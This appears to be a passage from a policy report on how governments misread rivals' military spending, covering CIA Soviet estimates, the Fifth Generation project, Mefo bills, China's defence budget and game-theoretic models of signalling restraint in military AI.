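The two countries spend the same amount in dollars, but B spends 57 percent as much as A in roubles. Both calculations are correct, and no exchange rate can reconcile them. Economists call this the index number problem, and the American economist Franklyn Holzman used it to criticize the CIA in a series of articles that began in 1980.

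In the CIA's estimates, operating costs, including pay, made up about 40 percent of Soviet military spending in roubles but more than 65 percent in dollars. The agency also updated the dollar estimate every year with current American pay. When Congress raised the pay of American troops, the estimated cost of the Soviet army therefore rose too, even if the army itself had not changed.

CIA officials knew that their dollar estimates of Soviet defense spending could mislead. In December 1981 the head of Soviet analysis briefed the agency's director, who planned to raise the Pentagon's use of the figures at a breakfast with the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger. The briefing, CIA's *Dollar Cost Analysis of Soviet Defense Activities* (1981), says that only rouble figures can measure the burden on the Soviet economy, and that the comparison of American and Soviet spending was "occasionally misused"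 and might cause as much confusion as insight. The Pentagon and Congress kept asking for the comparison because no other measure combined missiles, tanks and men in one number.

Dollar costs did work well for some questions. In *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, an insider's account, Noren recalls how the Pentagon used them to decide whether to build defences against a Soviet nuclear attack. For each extra dollar the Soviets spent on attack, the United States would have had to spend $3 to protect 70 percent of its industry, or $1 to protect only 40 percent, which made the defences a bad investment.

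### The revisions of 1976 and 1983

In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1975 to between 55 and 60 billion roubles, from the 34 billion it had given a year earlier. That is a rise of 62 to 76 percent, though people often call it a doubling. The estimated share of GNP rose from less than 8 percent to between 11 and 13 percent.

The revision added very little to the count of Soviet weapons. According to Noren, about 90 percent of the increase came from "changes in our understanding of ruble prices and costs", and the dollar estimate barely moved. The CIA had learned that Soviet industry used far more resources to produce the same forces than the agency had thought. A hawk could conclude that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice more for military power, while a dove could conclude that their economy could not bear the strain for long. The main effect in Washington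 was that senators and Pentagon officials lost confidence in the spending estimates, just as better technical intelligence was improving the counts they were based on.

William T. Lee, who had worked for the CIA, and the economist Steven Rosefielde thought the new estimate was still unreliable. They argued that the agency missed parts of the Soviet effort and understated how fast the weapons were improving. They also suspected that it had raised its estimate only because of a Soviet figure of 50 billion roubles for 1970, obtained through intelligence. The CIA replied that its work on prices would have led to the same result.

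Harrison notes the irony that, despite the bad feeling, the critics' rouble totals ended up close to the CIA's. Readers who agreed on the number could still disagree completely about what to do. Rosefielde concluded that the United States was not preparing enough for war, and Lee that it was too fond of arms control, because the Soviet economy had reached its limit and only the Americans could still expand.

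The CIA's next large error made the Soviet effort look too big. Through the late 1970s the agency reported that defence spending was rising by 4 to 5 percent a year. In April 1981 a study drawing on more than 40 research projects concluded that this growth would have to continue through the 1980s because the Soviets had so many weapons under development. In 1983 the CIA announced that weapons purchases had been flat since 1976. If purchases had grown by 4.5 percent a year, they would have been 30 percent higher by 1982.

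Noren, who generally defends the agency, writes that its analysis of Soviet intentions "missed the boat" in these years. Analysts saw what the Soviets had begun to develop and assumed that spending would follow. To explain the plateau, the CIA suggested technical delays, shortages of energy and materials, and perhaps a decision to spend less. A later draft, which the agency never issued, argued that Soviet planners had built the slowdown into their five-year plans. If the draft was right, the U.S. government had for years mistaken deliberate Soviet restraint for a continued buildup.

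Senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted the 1983 finding, which came as President Reagan's military build-up was gathering pace. Whatever their motives, they had one fair point. The earlier estimate of growth was wrong, but purchases that stay flat at a high level still add many weapons. CIA figures from after the revision show that between 1976 and 1983 the Soviets bought 1,100 intercontinental missiles, about 5,000 fighters and more than 15,000 tanks, or about 1,900 tanks a year.

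### What the Soviet errors cost

In *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare*, Holzman (1994) blamed the CIA's estimates for excess American spending, which he calculated at $500 to $800 billion from 1979 to 1988. A review committee appointed by the House intelligence committee had already expressed "serious reservations" about some of the CIA's methods, which it thought had made the estimates too high. Holzman considered the review committee too lenient.

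Holzman is right only if the estimates were too high and American leaders spent more because of them. Events after 1983 count against the second claim. The CIA lowered its estimate of Soviet growth, yet American defence budgets kept rising for another two years. Officials who wanted a build-up had plenty of other arguments for it.

Noel Firth and James Noren, who had worked on the CIA's estimates of Soviet defence spending, defended them in *Soviet Defense Spending* (1999), a history of that work. In his own account, Noren objects that the agency never described the relentless growth the public remembers. In its mature estimates, spending grew quickly in the 1960s and slowly after 1975, grew faster from 1985 to 1987, and then fell. Its share of GNP stayed between 14 and 16 percent from 1960 to 1990.

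Noren's other defence is weaker. He calls the CIA's forecasts of Soviet economic growth "remarkably accurate", but he compares them with the CIA's own later estimates of that growth, so he would not detect a bias that affected both.

Some readings of Soviet spending seem to have been right. After Stalin's death in 1953, the new premier, Georgi Malenkov, promised to put consumers first. The CIA judged that he meant it and that growth in defence spending would drop sharply over the next two years, and its later estimates show that spending fell. The agency's economists also used costs to restrain their colleagues' forecasts, objecting to one for fighter and missile production because the Soviet bloc would have needed a far larger electronics industry to achieve it.

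### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented a ten-year plan for "fifth generation" computers, which were to reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Work began in 1982 at ICOT, a new institute in Tokyo. Foreign accounts put the ministry's contribution at about $450 million, with companies expected to add roughly as much. The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan could take the lead in the computer industry.

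Other governments soon had programmes of their own.

| Programme | Began | Planned spending |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | About $450 million of public money over ten years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983 | $600 million over five years |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | About 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, half of it public |

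The American programme alone was to receive $120 million a year in public money, more than two and a half times as much as the Japanese one. IBM was spending over a billion dollars a year on research and development, so a comparison of the sums would have shown that Japan was not about to outspend its rivals. The worry still had some basis, because Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips after a joint research project that MITI had also supported.

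By the time the project ended in 1992, the Japanese government had spent about 54 billion yen. The $450 million reported in early accounts was worth over 100 billion yen at the 1983 exchange rate, so the government spent about half of what foreigners had expected. The difference is easy to miss in dollars because the yen had nearly doubled in value by 1992, when 54 billion yen was worth about $425 million.

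ICOT built working parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, and wrote the software to run them. But it had designed special hardware for logical reasoning, and cheap general-purpose machines soon did that work well enough. The computers had almost no commercial success, and in 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone.

Its American rival, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, spent about $1 billion over ten years. It helped advance parallel computing and speech recognition but did not achieve the general machine intelligence in its plan.

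Foreign readers were right that Japan wanted to lead in computing, but they treated a research plan as a forecast. Some readers of China's 2017 AI plan later made a similar mistake when they took an output target for a budget. How far the misreading of Japan's plan caused the Western programmes is less clear. Researchers in the United States and Britain had wanted more money before 1981, and Japan gave them an argument that politicians would listen to. The money was not necessarily wasted, since a government can fund useful research in response to an imaginary threat.

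### Spending that readers missed

Nazi Germany paid for much of its early rearmament outside the budget. In 1933, at the government's request, four large companies set up a shell company with capital of only 1 million Reichsmarks. It was called Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft ("metallurgical research company"), or Mefo.

After delivering guns to the army, an arms maker drew a bill on Mefo that promised payment later. The state guaranteed the bill, so the arms maker could sell it to the central bank for cash at once. The public accounts showed neither the expense nor the debt until the bill fell due, up to five years later. Mefo bills had raised about 12 billion Reichsmarks by 1938. In the first two years they covered roughly half of military spending.

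The published budget left out about half of Germany's military spending but still gave some warning. It showed a steep rise for 1934, which France interpreted correctly and cited that April when it refused to negotiate further over how much Germany could legally rearm.

British estimates of German strength, which relied more on counts of factories and aircraft, were too low at first. By 1938 they were too high in one important respect, as ministers feared a devastating air attack on London that the German air force could not yet carry out.

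The United States hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from most of Congress. The War Department took the money from broad headings such as "expediting production" and told only a few congressional leaders what the money was for. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war contracts, began asking about a huge plant in Washington state, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded him to stop.

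The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war. A foreign analyst with every appropriations act could not have found it, because any estimate of total war spending would have been uncertain by more than $2 billion.

Georgy Flyorov inferred the project from the absence of papers in Western physics journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, and he searched the journals to see how foreign physicists had responded. They had published nothing about it. His guess was correct, but Stalin's government did not depend on it, since Soviet spies had reported in 1941 on British plans for a bomb. Because the project was so small beside the rest of the war effort, both the missing papers and the spies' reports were better evidence than the budget.

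### The dispute over China's military budget

*Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (2024), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that the debate over China's defense budget closely resembles the old one about Soviet prices. It calls on the US government to train economists to estimate China's budget and to publish its estimates.

Few experts doubt that Beijing's published figure for military spending is too low. The Pentagon judged in December 2025 that true spending in 2024 was probably 32 to 63 percent higher, according to Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026). In 2002 it thought true spending might be four times the official figure. *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that the official figures may have become more accurate since then. For 2025 it compares an official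 budget of about $246.5 billion with estimates of $335.5 billion from SIPRI and $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies.

Other estimates are twice as high. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calculated that China's military budget could have reached $711 billion in 2022, according to National Review's *China's Hidden Military Spending*. *New Estimate Of Chinese Military Spending Doesn't Hold Water* (2024), from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, dismissed this as a "fantasy number". It accepted that China leaves items out of its budget and pays less for many things, but did not accept that these facts could justify so large a total.

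*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) traces the highest estimates to two errors. Some analysts add the coast guard, the paramilitary police and veterans' benefits to China's defence budget but leave the equivalents out of America's. Some also convert all military spending from yuan into dollars at a single economy-wide purchasing power rate, which reflects how much a currency buys at home.

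A single exchange rate misvalues Chinese spending because some things are cheap in China and others are not. In 2017 a dollar was worth 6.8 yuan on the market. By the World Bank's figures, buying what a dollar bought in the United States took 4.2 yuan across the whole economy but 9.3 yuan for machinery and equipment. China often has to import advanced parts or pay to develop its own. A billion yuan of weapons was worth $147 million at the market rate and $108 million at the equipment rate, but an analyst who used the economy-wide rate would value them at $238 million, more than twice the equipment-rate figure.

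Soldiers cost less in China than in America, but the difference is easy to overstate. The Australian economist Peter Robertson calculated in 2019 that 1.2 yuan bought as much military labour as a dollar. Fravel and his colleagues compared actual pay. An American sergeant with up to two years in the rank earned about $2,730 a month and a Chinese one about 7,300 yuan, a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar. They also question whether the two sergeants are equivalent.

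Using separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment, Fravel and his colleagues estimated China's military spending in 2024 at $471 billion and comparable American spending at up to $1.3 trillion, which puts China's at about 36 percent of America's. China's headline budget of $232 billion was 28 percent of the American one, $825 billion. Their method therefore doubles the Chinese figure but changes the ratio much less. Fravel and his colleagues also compared the $700 billion claim with China's actual forces and found fewer modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than that much money should have bought.

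Robertson still arrives at a much higher ratio. His *The Military Rise of China* (2023) put China's defence budget at 59 percent of America's. His update in the University of Western Australia's *European countries catching up to US on military spend* (2026) puts it at about $600 billion for 2025, or 64 percent.

These two estimates disagree very little about hidden spending. At market exchange rates, Fravel and his colleagues count $333 billion for 2024, and Robertson builds on SIPRI's data, which give $335.5 billion for 2025. The difference in dollars comes almost entirely from how they adjust for prices. Fravel's team multiplies by about 1.4 and Robertson by about 1.8. Robertson's percentage also implies an American total of about $940 billion, presumably because he leaves out most of the veterans' benefits that Fravel's team includes. Dividing the team's $471 billion by Robertson's American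 total gives 50 percent, so about half the gap between 36 and 64 percent depends on what counts as American defence spending.

China's shift towards advanced weapons may narrow the dispute over prices. CSIS reports that equipment took 42.4 percent of the official budget in 2024, the highest share on record, so cheap labour has less effect on the total. There are not yet any Chinese archives to show which side is closer to the true figure.

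Fravel and his colleagues warn that an exaggerated figure could provoke an overreaction or lead Washington to give up on Asia as a lost cause. It could also encourage "hotheads in China" who want to believe that their country has caught up.

### Why famous failures give no error rate

Nobody appears to have measured how often governments or analysts read a rival's spending correctly. Such a study would need a complete list of readings recorded before the outcome was known, and would have to score each against the rival's own records. Harrison compares many estimates for one country but has no settled answer to score them against. Yarhi-Milo's archival study did not try to establish who was right.

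The cases in the table below can't replace that study. Writers chose most of them because something went wrong, and a correct reading rarely leads to a congressional inquiry or a book. Eight errors might come from ten attempts or ten thousand. Records also survive and become public unevenly. Historians can read the German accounts because Germany lost the war, while the Chinese accounts remain closed.

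Even the CIA's long series of Soviet estimates provides fewer tests than it seems to. The agency repeated one wrong assumption about arms purchases for about six years, which should count as one error rather than six. Acting on a reading can also help make it true. Noren reports that Soviet planners used intelligence on Western weapons plans when they drew up their own. If the United States armed because it overestimated the Soviet Union, and Soviet planners then armed in reply, the overestimate would have begun to look accurate.

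The table can still help an analyst decide what to check first. All three misleading official budgets published figures that were too low. Outsiders' estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and none of these errors came mainly from miscounting weapons.

| Case | The reading | The later finding | Direction | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget, 1934 | 1.7 billion roubles for defence | 5.8 billion | Too low | The government falsified the figure |
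| German budgets, 1934–38 | The published military sums | About 12 billion Reichsmarks more | Too low | Mefo bills stayed outside the budget |
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | No atomic project in the appropriations | About $2 billion | Missed | Broad wartime headings hid the money |
| CIA rouble estimate for 1975 | 34 billion roubles | 55–60 billion | Too low | Analysts had the wrong Soviet prices |
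| CIA on Soviet arms purchases, 1976–82 | Steady growth | No growth | Too high | Analysts assumed that money would follow projects under development |
| Soviet budget, 1980 | 17.1 billion roubles | At least 48.9 billion | Too low | Planners put weapons and research under civilian headings |
| Fifth Generation project, 1982–92 | Japan would take the lead in computing | Half the expected yen and almost no sales | Too high | Readers took a plan for a forecast |
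| China's military budget, 2022–24 | About $700 billion | Rival estimates of $471 billion (2024) and $600 billion (2025) | Probably too high, still in dispute | Analysts used unsuitable exchange rates and counted more items for China |

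## Why restraint is hard to signal

The Soviet Union kept proposing cuts in military budgets while it hid most of its own spending. A government that sincerely wanted cuts would have made the same proposals. A state that means to hold back on military AI likewise has trouble convincing its rivals, because they know that a state planning to attack them would also promise restraint.

A general promise of peaceful intentions is cheap talk, since the sender loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative in some negotiations. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, models two states bargaining over two issues at once. A state that admits it cares less about one issue gives up its chance of concessions there, which makes its claim to care about the other easier to believe. A general promise of peaceful intentions involves no such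 sacrifice, so to be believed, the sender has to do something that an insincere state would lose too much by copying.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

In the 1950s, the United States needed others to believe that it would go to war to defend its interests around the world. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can gain this credibility by tying its own hands, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. The political scientist James Fearon later compared this method with another, sinking costs, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty, usually from voters, that applies only if they break their word. They sink costs by taking on an expense at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average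 by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes these methods by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether its later conduct changes that cost. These distinctions allow four combinations, so the paper adds two mechanisms. The sender bears an installment cost later, whatever it does. It bears a reducible cost up front but can recover some of it by keeping its word. The last column below gives an invented example of each for a state that wants to show restraint in AI.

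| Mechanism | When the state pays | Can its later conduct change the cost? | Example for resolve | Example for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Mobilising troops | Scrapping a military computing centre |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public vow to defend an ally | A public promise to cap military AI spending |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Upkeep of a base abroad | Yearly payments for foreign inspectors at data centres |
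| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers money or losses if it keeps its word | Bomb shelters | A deposit that a third party returns if the state keeps to its cap |

One act often combines several of these costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. Quek gives $384 million as the total cost of special facilities for nuclear weapons at existing local air bases, and roughly estimates the upkeep of a single base at $260 million a year. An observer who looked only at the construction budget would miss most of the signal.

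Reducible costs may explain why fairly small gestures sometimes impress a rival. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo Bay. The evacuation did little to help his forces win, but it reduced what he stood to lose in a war, which made his threat more believable. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev saw the report shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement. He had also learned that US forces were on higher alert, so nobody can say how much the hospital report mattered.

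### Why resolve is easier to show

A state can show that it will fight by buying weapons, which it then keeps, but a state that gives up weapons to show that it won't attack becomes weaker against everyone, including countries it wasn't signaling to. Yoder argues that honest states therefore hesitate to send strong signals of restraint. Dishonest states can then pass for honest ones by sending weak signals too.

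Public promises of restraint also bind leaders less than public threats do. Voters may punish a leader who makes a threat and backs down, because the leader looks weak. But voters who distrust a rival have little reason to punish a leader who promised that rival restraint and then built up the armed forces. Allies might object to the broken promise, but this matters only if they dislike the build-up and could manage without the alliance.

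Restraint is even harder to signal than a threat when the balance of power is changing. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing once it is stronger, so its threats remain believable, but its restraint may only reflect its current weakness. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which mostly cooperated with American-led institutions. A hostile China would have done the same to avoid containment while it grew, so American observers could learn little from its cooperation. For the same reason, a call for limits on military AI is weak evidence of restraint when it comes from the country that is behind.

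When a state makes a concession, its rival may also not know which of the state's aims it reflects. China could want control of the South China Sea to extract natural resources, gain regional military power, control shipping, or satisfy a sense of national identity, and the United States has more reason to fear some of these motives than others. Similarly, a government might cut its budget for drone swarms because it has become more peaceful, or because it would rather spend the money on cyber attacks, which its rival may fear more.

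### A cut that only a restrained state would make

Suppose a state is either restrained or aggressive and its rival can't tell which. An arms cut would lower a restrained state's payoff by 3, because the state would be less secure. It would lower an aggressive state's payoff by 9, because that state would also lose the chance to use the arms for conquest. If the rival responds with trust, it builds fewer weapons of its own, which raises the payoff of either kind of state by 5.

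| | Restrained state | Aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of trust | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the cut | 3 | 9 |
| Gain from cutting | +2 | −4 |

Only the restrained state cuts its research budget, so a rival that sees the cut can conclude that the state is restrained. The signal works only if trust is worth between 3 and 9. Below that range neither kind of state would cut, and above it both would.

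The result also depends on whether the state has other enemies. If it does, a restrained state might lose 6 from the cut instead of 3, and would then keep its arms. A rival that took this as proof of aggression would be wrong. The United States is in this position with China, because it also wants to deter Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### Starting with a smaller step

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He discussed Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War as an example. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of his model with two rounds. Both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and choose again. The second round has these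 payoffs:

| Outcome | Benign state gets | Hostile state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by *s*, its relative importance. If *s* is very small, a hostile state will cooperate at first to set up a more valuable betrayal. If *s* is very large, a benign state won't risk cooperating.

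Let *t* be the chance that the other state is benign, and suppose that the other state cooperates in the first round only if it is. A hostile state that defects at once expects to gain 2*st*, and cooperation then ends. If it pretends to be benign, it expects *s*(2*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* from betraying a benign partner in the second. Pretending is no longer more profitable than defecting at once when *s* reaches 2*t*. A similar calculation for a benign state gives an upper limit on *s* of 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) when *t* is below one half.

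| Chance that the other state is benign | Smallest first step that exposes a hostile state | Largest first step that a benign state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Kydd later concluded that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. The table supports his conclusion, but the range of suitable steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. When trust is at 10 percent, the first step has to be worth between a fifth and a quarter of what comes later. Two governments could hardly choose a step within that range in AI, where they don't know what the later stakes will be.

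### A sacrifice that an aggressive state would copy

Both kinds of state valued trust equally in the arms-cut example. That may not hold if trust gives a state time to build a lasting lead in AI. Suppose a restrained state gains 10 from trust because its rival doesn't attack before the lead arrives. An aggressive state gains the same 10, plus 20 from exploiting the lead later.

Now suppose that each state can win the rival's trust by accepting a sunk cost, such as scrapping a computing centre. At a cost of 8, the restrained state gains 2 overall and the aggressive state gains 22, so both accept. At a cost of 12, only the aggressive state accepts. The rival can't set a cost that only the restrained state would accept.

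Patell and Guest prove this for sunk costs in general. In their model, a restrained state will spend up to what it would lose in the war it avoids, while an aggressive state will spend that amount plus its gain from domination. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since both kinds of state incur them whatever they do later. A cut could still distinguish the two if a restrained state lost less than 10 from it and an aggressive one lost more than 30, but it would have to destroy most of the aggressive state's future lead.

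A penalty that applies only if the state exploits its lead works better. If an aggressive state would gain 20 by exploiting its lead, a penalty of 25 makes it better off leaving the lead unused, while a penalty of 15 would still leave it a net gain of 5 from exploiting it. Both kinds of state would accept the larger penalty in exchange for trust, so the rival usually doesn't learn which kind it faces, but it has less need to know because neither would exploit the lead. In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty can also reveal an aggressive state, but only one that would rather fight at once than leave its lead unused.

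### Do people believe costly signals?

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played it for small sums of money. Each player knew the chance that the other was benign, which was a third, a half or two thirds. As the model predicts, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Cooperation in the first round was also better evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest.

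But low trust reduced cooperation more than the theory predicts. When the chance of a benign partner was one in three, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. These players knew the true odds and risked very little, whereas governments have to guess the odds and could lose a war.

Quek tested his four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults in 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and had accepted a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

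| Mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When the cost was low, only reducible costs made the threat more believable. With the other mechanisms, a small sacrifice was no better than none, perhaps because it looked half-hearted. Quek concludes that every mechanism can improve credibility when the cost is high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak, because the rise in credibility from 4.00 to 4.35 was not statistically significant.

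The ranking of the mechanisms is also doubtful. A threat that costs nothing should be equally believable under all four, yet the scores for such threats range from 3.11 to 4.45. For every mechanism except reducible costs, this gap is larger than the effect of a high cost. The wording of the descriptions may therefore have mattered about as much as the costs.

Everyone in this experiment judged a threat, so the results may not apply to promises of restraint. According to Yoder, experiments on such promises have found that the domestic penalty for breaking them is weaker than for threats, or absent. But Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), who concludes that these penalties can make assurances credible. A government that relies on a public promise alone therefore takes a risk. Even an action that requires real sacrifice may not persuade the other side's leaders. Yarhi-Milo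 found in the archives that leaders sometimes ignored such actions by an adversary.

### Restraint by a state with a lead in AI

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test AI models (tied hands), large testing facilities (sunk costs), tools that track the chips in data centres (installment costs) and models that are easier to interpret (reducible costs).

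Some signals of restraint, such as building testing facilities, would do little to distinguish restrained states from aggressive ones. An aggressive state would build these facilities anyway, because it also wants weapons that it has tested and understands. Accounting for chips is more promising because it would hinder a state that planned to use some of them in secret.

CSET also warns that governments and companies may send conflicting messages. The United States would have this problem even within its own government, since Hegseth tells the Pentagon in his January memo to treat military AI as a race. If the State Department promised restraint, a rival would have to decide whether to believe it or the Pentagon.

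Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which AI gives the United States a lead so large that it could threaten another country's survival. They doubt that such a lead is technically possible, but a rival that feared one might attack first. They identify two problems for any American promise of restraint.

The power-shift problem is that a penalty that would deter a state today may not deter it once it is much stronger. Other countries might no longer be able to punish it. If AI made the American economy several times larger, a deposit that looks enormous now could become trivial. In the example above, the penalty of 25 would no longer deter the state if its gain from exploiting the lead rose from 20 to 40.

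The type-shift problem is that a restrained government may become aggressive, either because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones. Suppose a rival would lose 10 by fighting a preventive war and 100 if the United States exploited its lead. The rival should hold back only if the chance of exploitation is at most 10 percent. If an aggressive government has a 3 percent chance of taking over each year, the chance over five years is about 14 percent, so the rival would attack.

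Patell and Guest also apply this threshold to tied hands, but it needs qualifying there. A penalty larger than any future government's gain would also deter an aggressive successor. A change of government matters if the successor values domination more than its predecessors expected, or if it can cancel the penalty.

A foreclosure guarantee would avoid both problems by making it impossible to exploit an AI lead. The United States might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when an operator asks. A rival that was certain of this would have no reason to fear the US lead. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and the rival would have to inspect the known systems and rule out secret ones. Even a system with these limits could invent weapons that work without it, or help build a successor without the limits.

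Patell and Guest reply that real rivals are less certain than the rival in the hardest case. Real rivals may doubt that such a lead is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it against them. These doubts lower the standard a promise of restraint has to meet. With all else as before, a rival that is sure of the lead will tolerate only a 10 percent chance that the United States exploits it. A rival that sees a one in four chance of the lead will tolerate a 40 percent chance of exploitation, because a quarter of 40 percent is 10 percent. A rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the restraint has to last only until then.

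This is a good reason to try modest measures, but their effect may not last. If progress in AI convinces the rival that the United States has an even chance of gaining the lead, the risk of exploitation the rival can tolerate falls from 40 to 20 percent. Promises that were good enough before would then need reinforcement just when the United States had most to gain from breaking them.

### What follows for budgets

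A published budget cut is useful as a signal because the rival can see it, but a government can restore the money the next year. In the arms-cut example, the aggressive state lost 9 because it gave up its arms for good. If it could rebuild them quickly and lost only 4, it would make the cut too, gain 5 in trust and come out 1 ahead. Destroying chips or closing a laboratory is harder to reverse than leaving a budget line empty for a year.

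The size of a cut also depends on the starting point. Washington could offer to give up the $53.6 billion in mandatory money that the Pentagon requested for DAWG, but by late November Congress was unlikely to grant most of it, so Washington would be giving up almost nothing. A cut from last year's actual spending is a better signal than a cut from a request, because officials can inflate a request beforehand. A cut that Congress forces on the Pentagon also does not show that the Pentagon wants restraint.

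A government can also move the work to secret programmes. Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon stop using "waived" special access programmes for weapons derived from AI. Under a waiver, the defence secretary can leave information out of reports to Congress and tell only a few members and staff. Ending the waivers would let more legislators watch the spending, though Beijing would still have to trust what they said about it. Announcing the change could also alarm Beijing by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

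Private spending makes a government cut look small. Even if the Pentagon cancelled its entire request for autonomy and AI, big American technology companies would keep building data centres. Chinese military researchers who treat Google's abilities as part of American state power would see little restraint in the cancellation.

Falling prices can cancel out a budget cut. If the price of computing halves in two years, a government that cuts its computing budget by a fifth over that time can still buy 60 percent more than before (0.8 × 2 = 1.6). It would have to halve the budget just to keep its purchases level. A limit on computing power would avoid this problem, but a rival would then need to inspect data centres as well as read the accounts.

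Spending can also serve as the penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest propose an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the state keeps its word. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and keep using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Since the chips could stay there indefinitely, the United States couldn't wait to get them back before attacking.

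The host would need to hold enough chips that losing them would outweigh what the United States could gain from an attack, and nobody knows how large that gain would be. A much stronger United States might also take the chips back by force, unless the host destroyed them as soon as it noticed the attack. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to such a scheme today. An ordinary spending cap is far easier to adopt, but a government that breaks it loses little unless it has also put something at stake.

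## Signals of restraint that states have tried

Governments have often tried to reassure rivals with measures much simpler than an escrow of AI chips. During the Cold War they cut budgets, destroyed weapons and sent soldiers home. How much a rival could learn from these acts depended mainly on whether it could check them and whether the sender had given up anything it wanted to keep.

### Budget cuts "by mutual example"

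At talks in Moscow in the summer of 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested that both superpowers freeze or reduce their military spending. In its history of the Johnson years, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency writes that the United States did not want such an agreement, and that the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, mentioned the problem of verifying one. American officials instead proposed "mutual example", in which each side would make its own cuts without a treaty and watch what the other did.

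The Soviet Union announced a cut in military spending before the United States did. In December 1963, NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet Budget More For Farming, Less For Arms* reported that Soviet military spending would fall by 600 million roubles, or about 4 percent, to 13.3 billion in 1964. *Defense* (1963), from the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, put the planned American cut at about $1 billion out of $52 billion, or 2 percent. One press preview put the American cut at almost $3 billion by counting from the previous year's request.

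Neither side could check the other's figures, and American officials doubted that the Soviet budget cut meant much. The Soviet press was more informative. Khrushchev had also said that he was considering a troop cut, and *Soviet Military Demonstrates Resistance to Threatened Force Cuts* (1964), a report by the American Foreign Broadcast Information Service, tracked the reaction. In the following month, two Soviet marshals mentioned the budget cut in print, but none mentioned the troop cut. The army newspaper, *Red Star*, carried foreign reports about the smaller budget but omitted the possible troop cut. The marshals apparently minded losing troops far more than losing 600 million roubles from the published budget, perhaps because they knew how little that budget covered.

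Becker's 1977 RAND paper, *Soviet Proposals for International Reduction of Military Budgets*, says that the American and Soviet governments apparently cut their military budgets for reasons other than signalling restraint. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was already closing 33 bases and depots to save money. A rival learns little from a cut that a government would have made anyway. According to TIME's *Defense*, President Johnson also told Congress that American defences were stronger than ever while costing slightly less, which would have done little to reassure Soviet readers.

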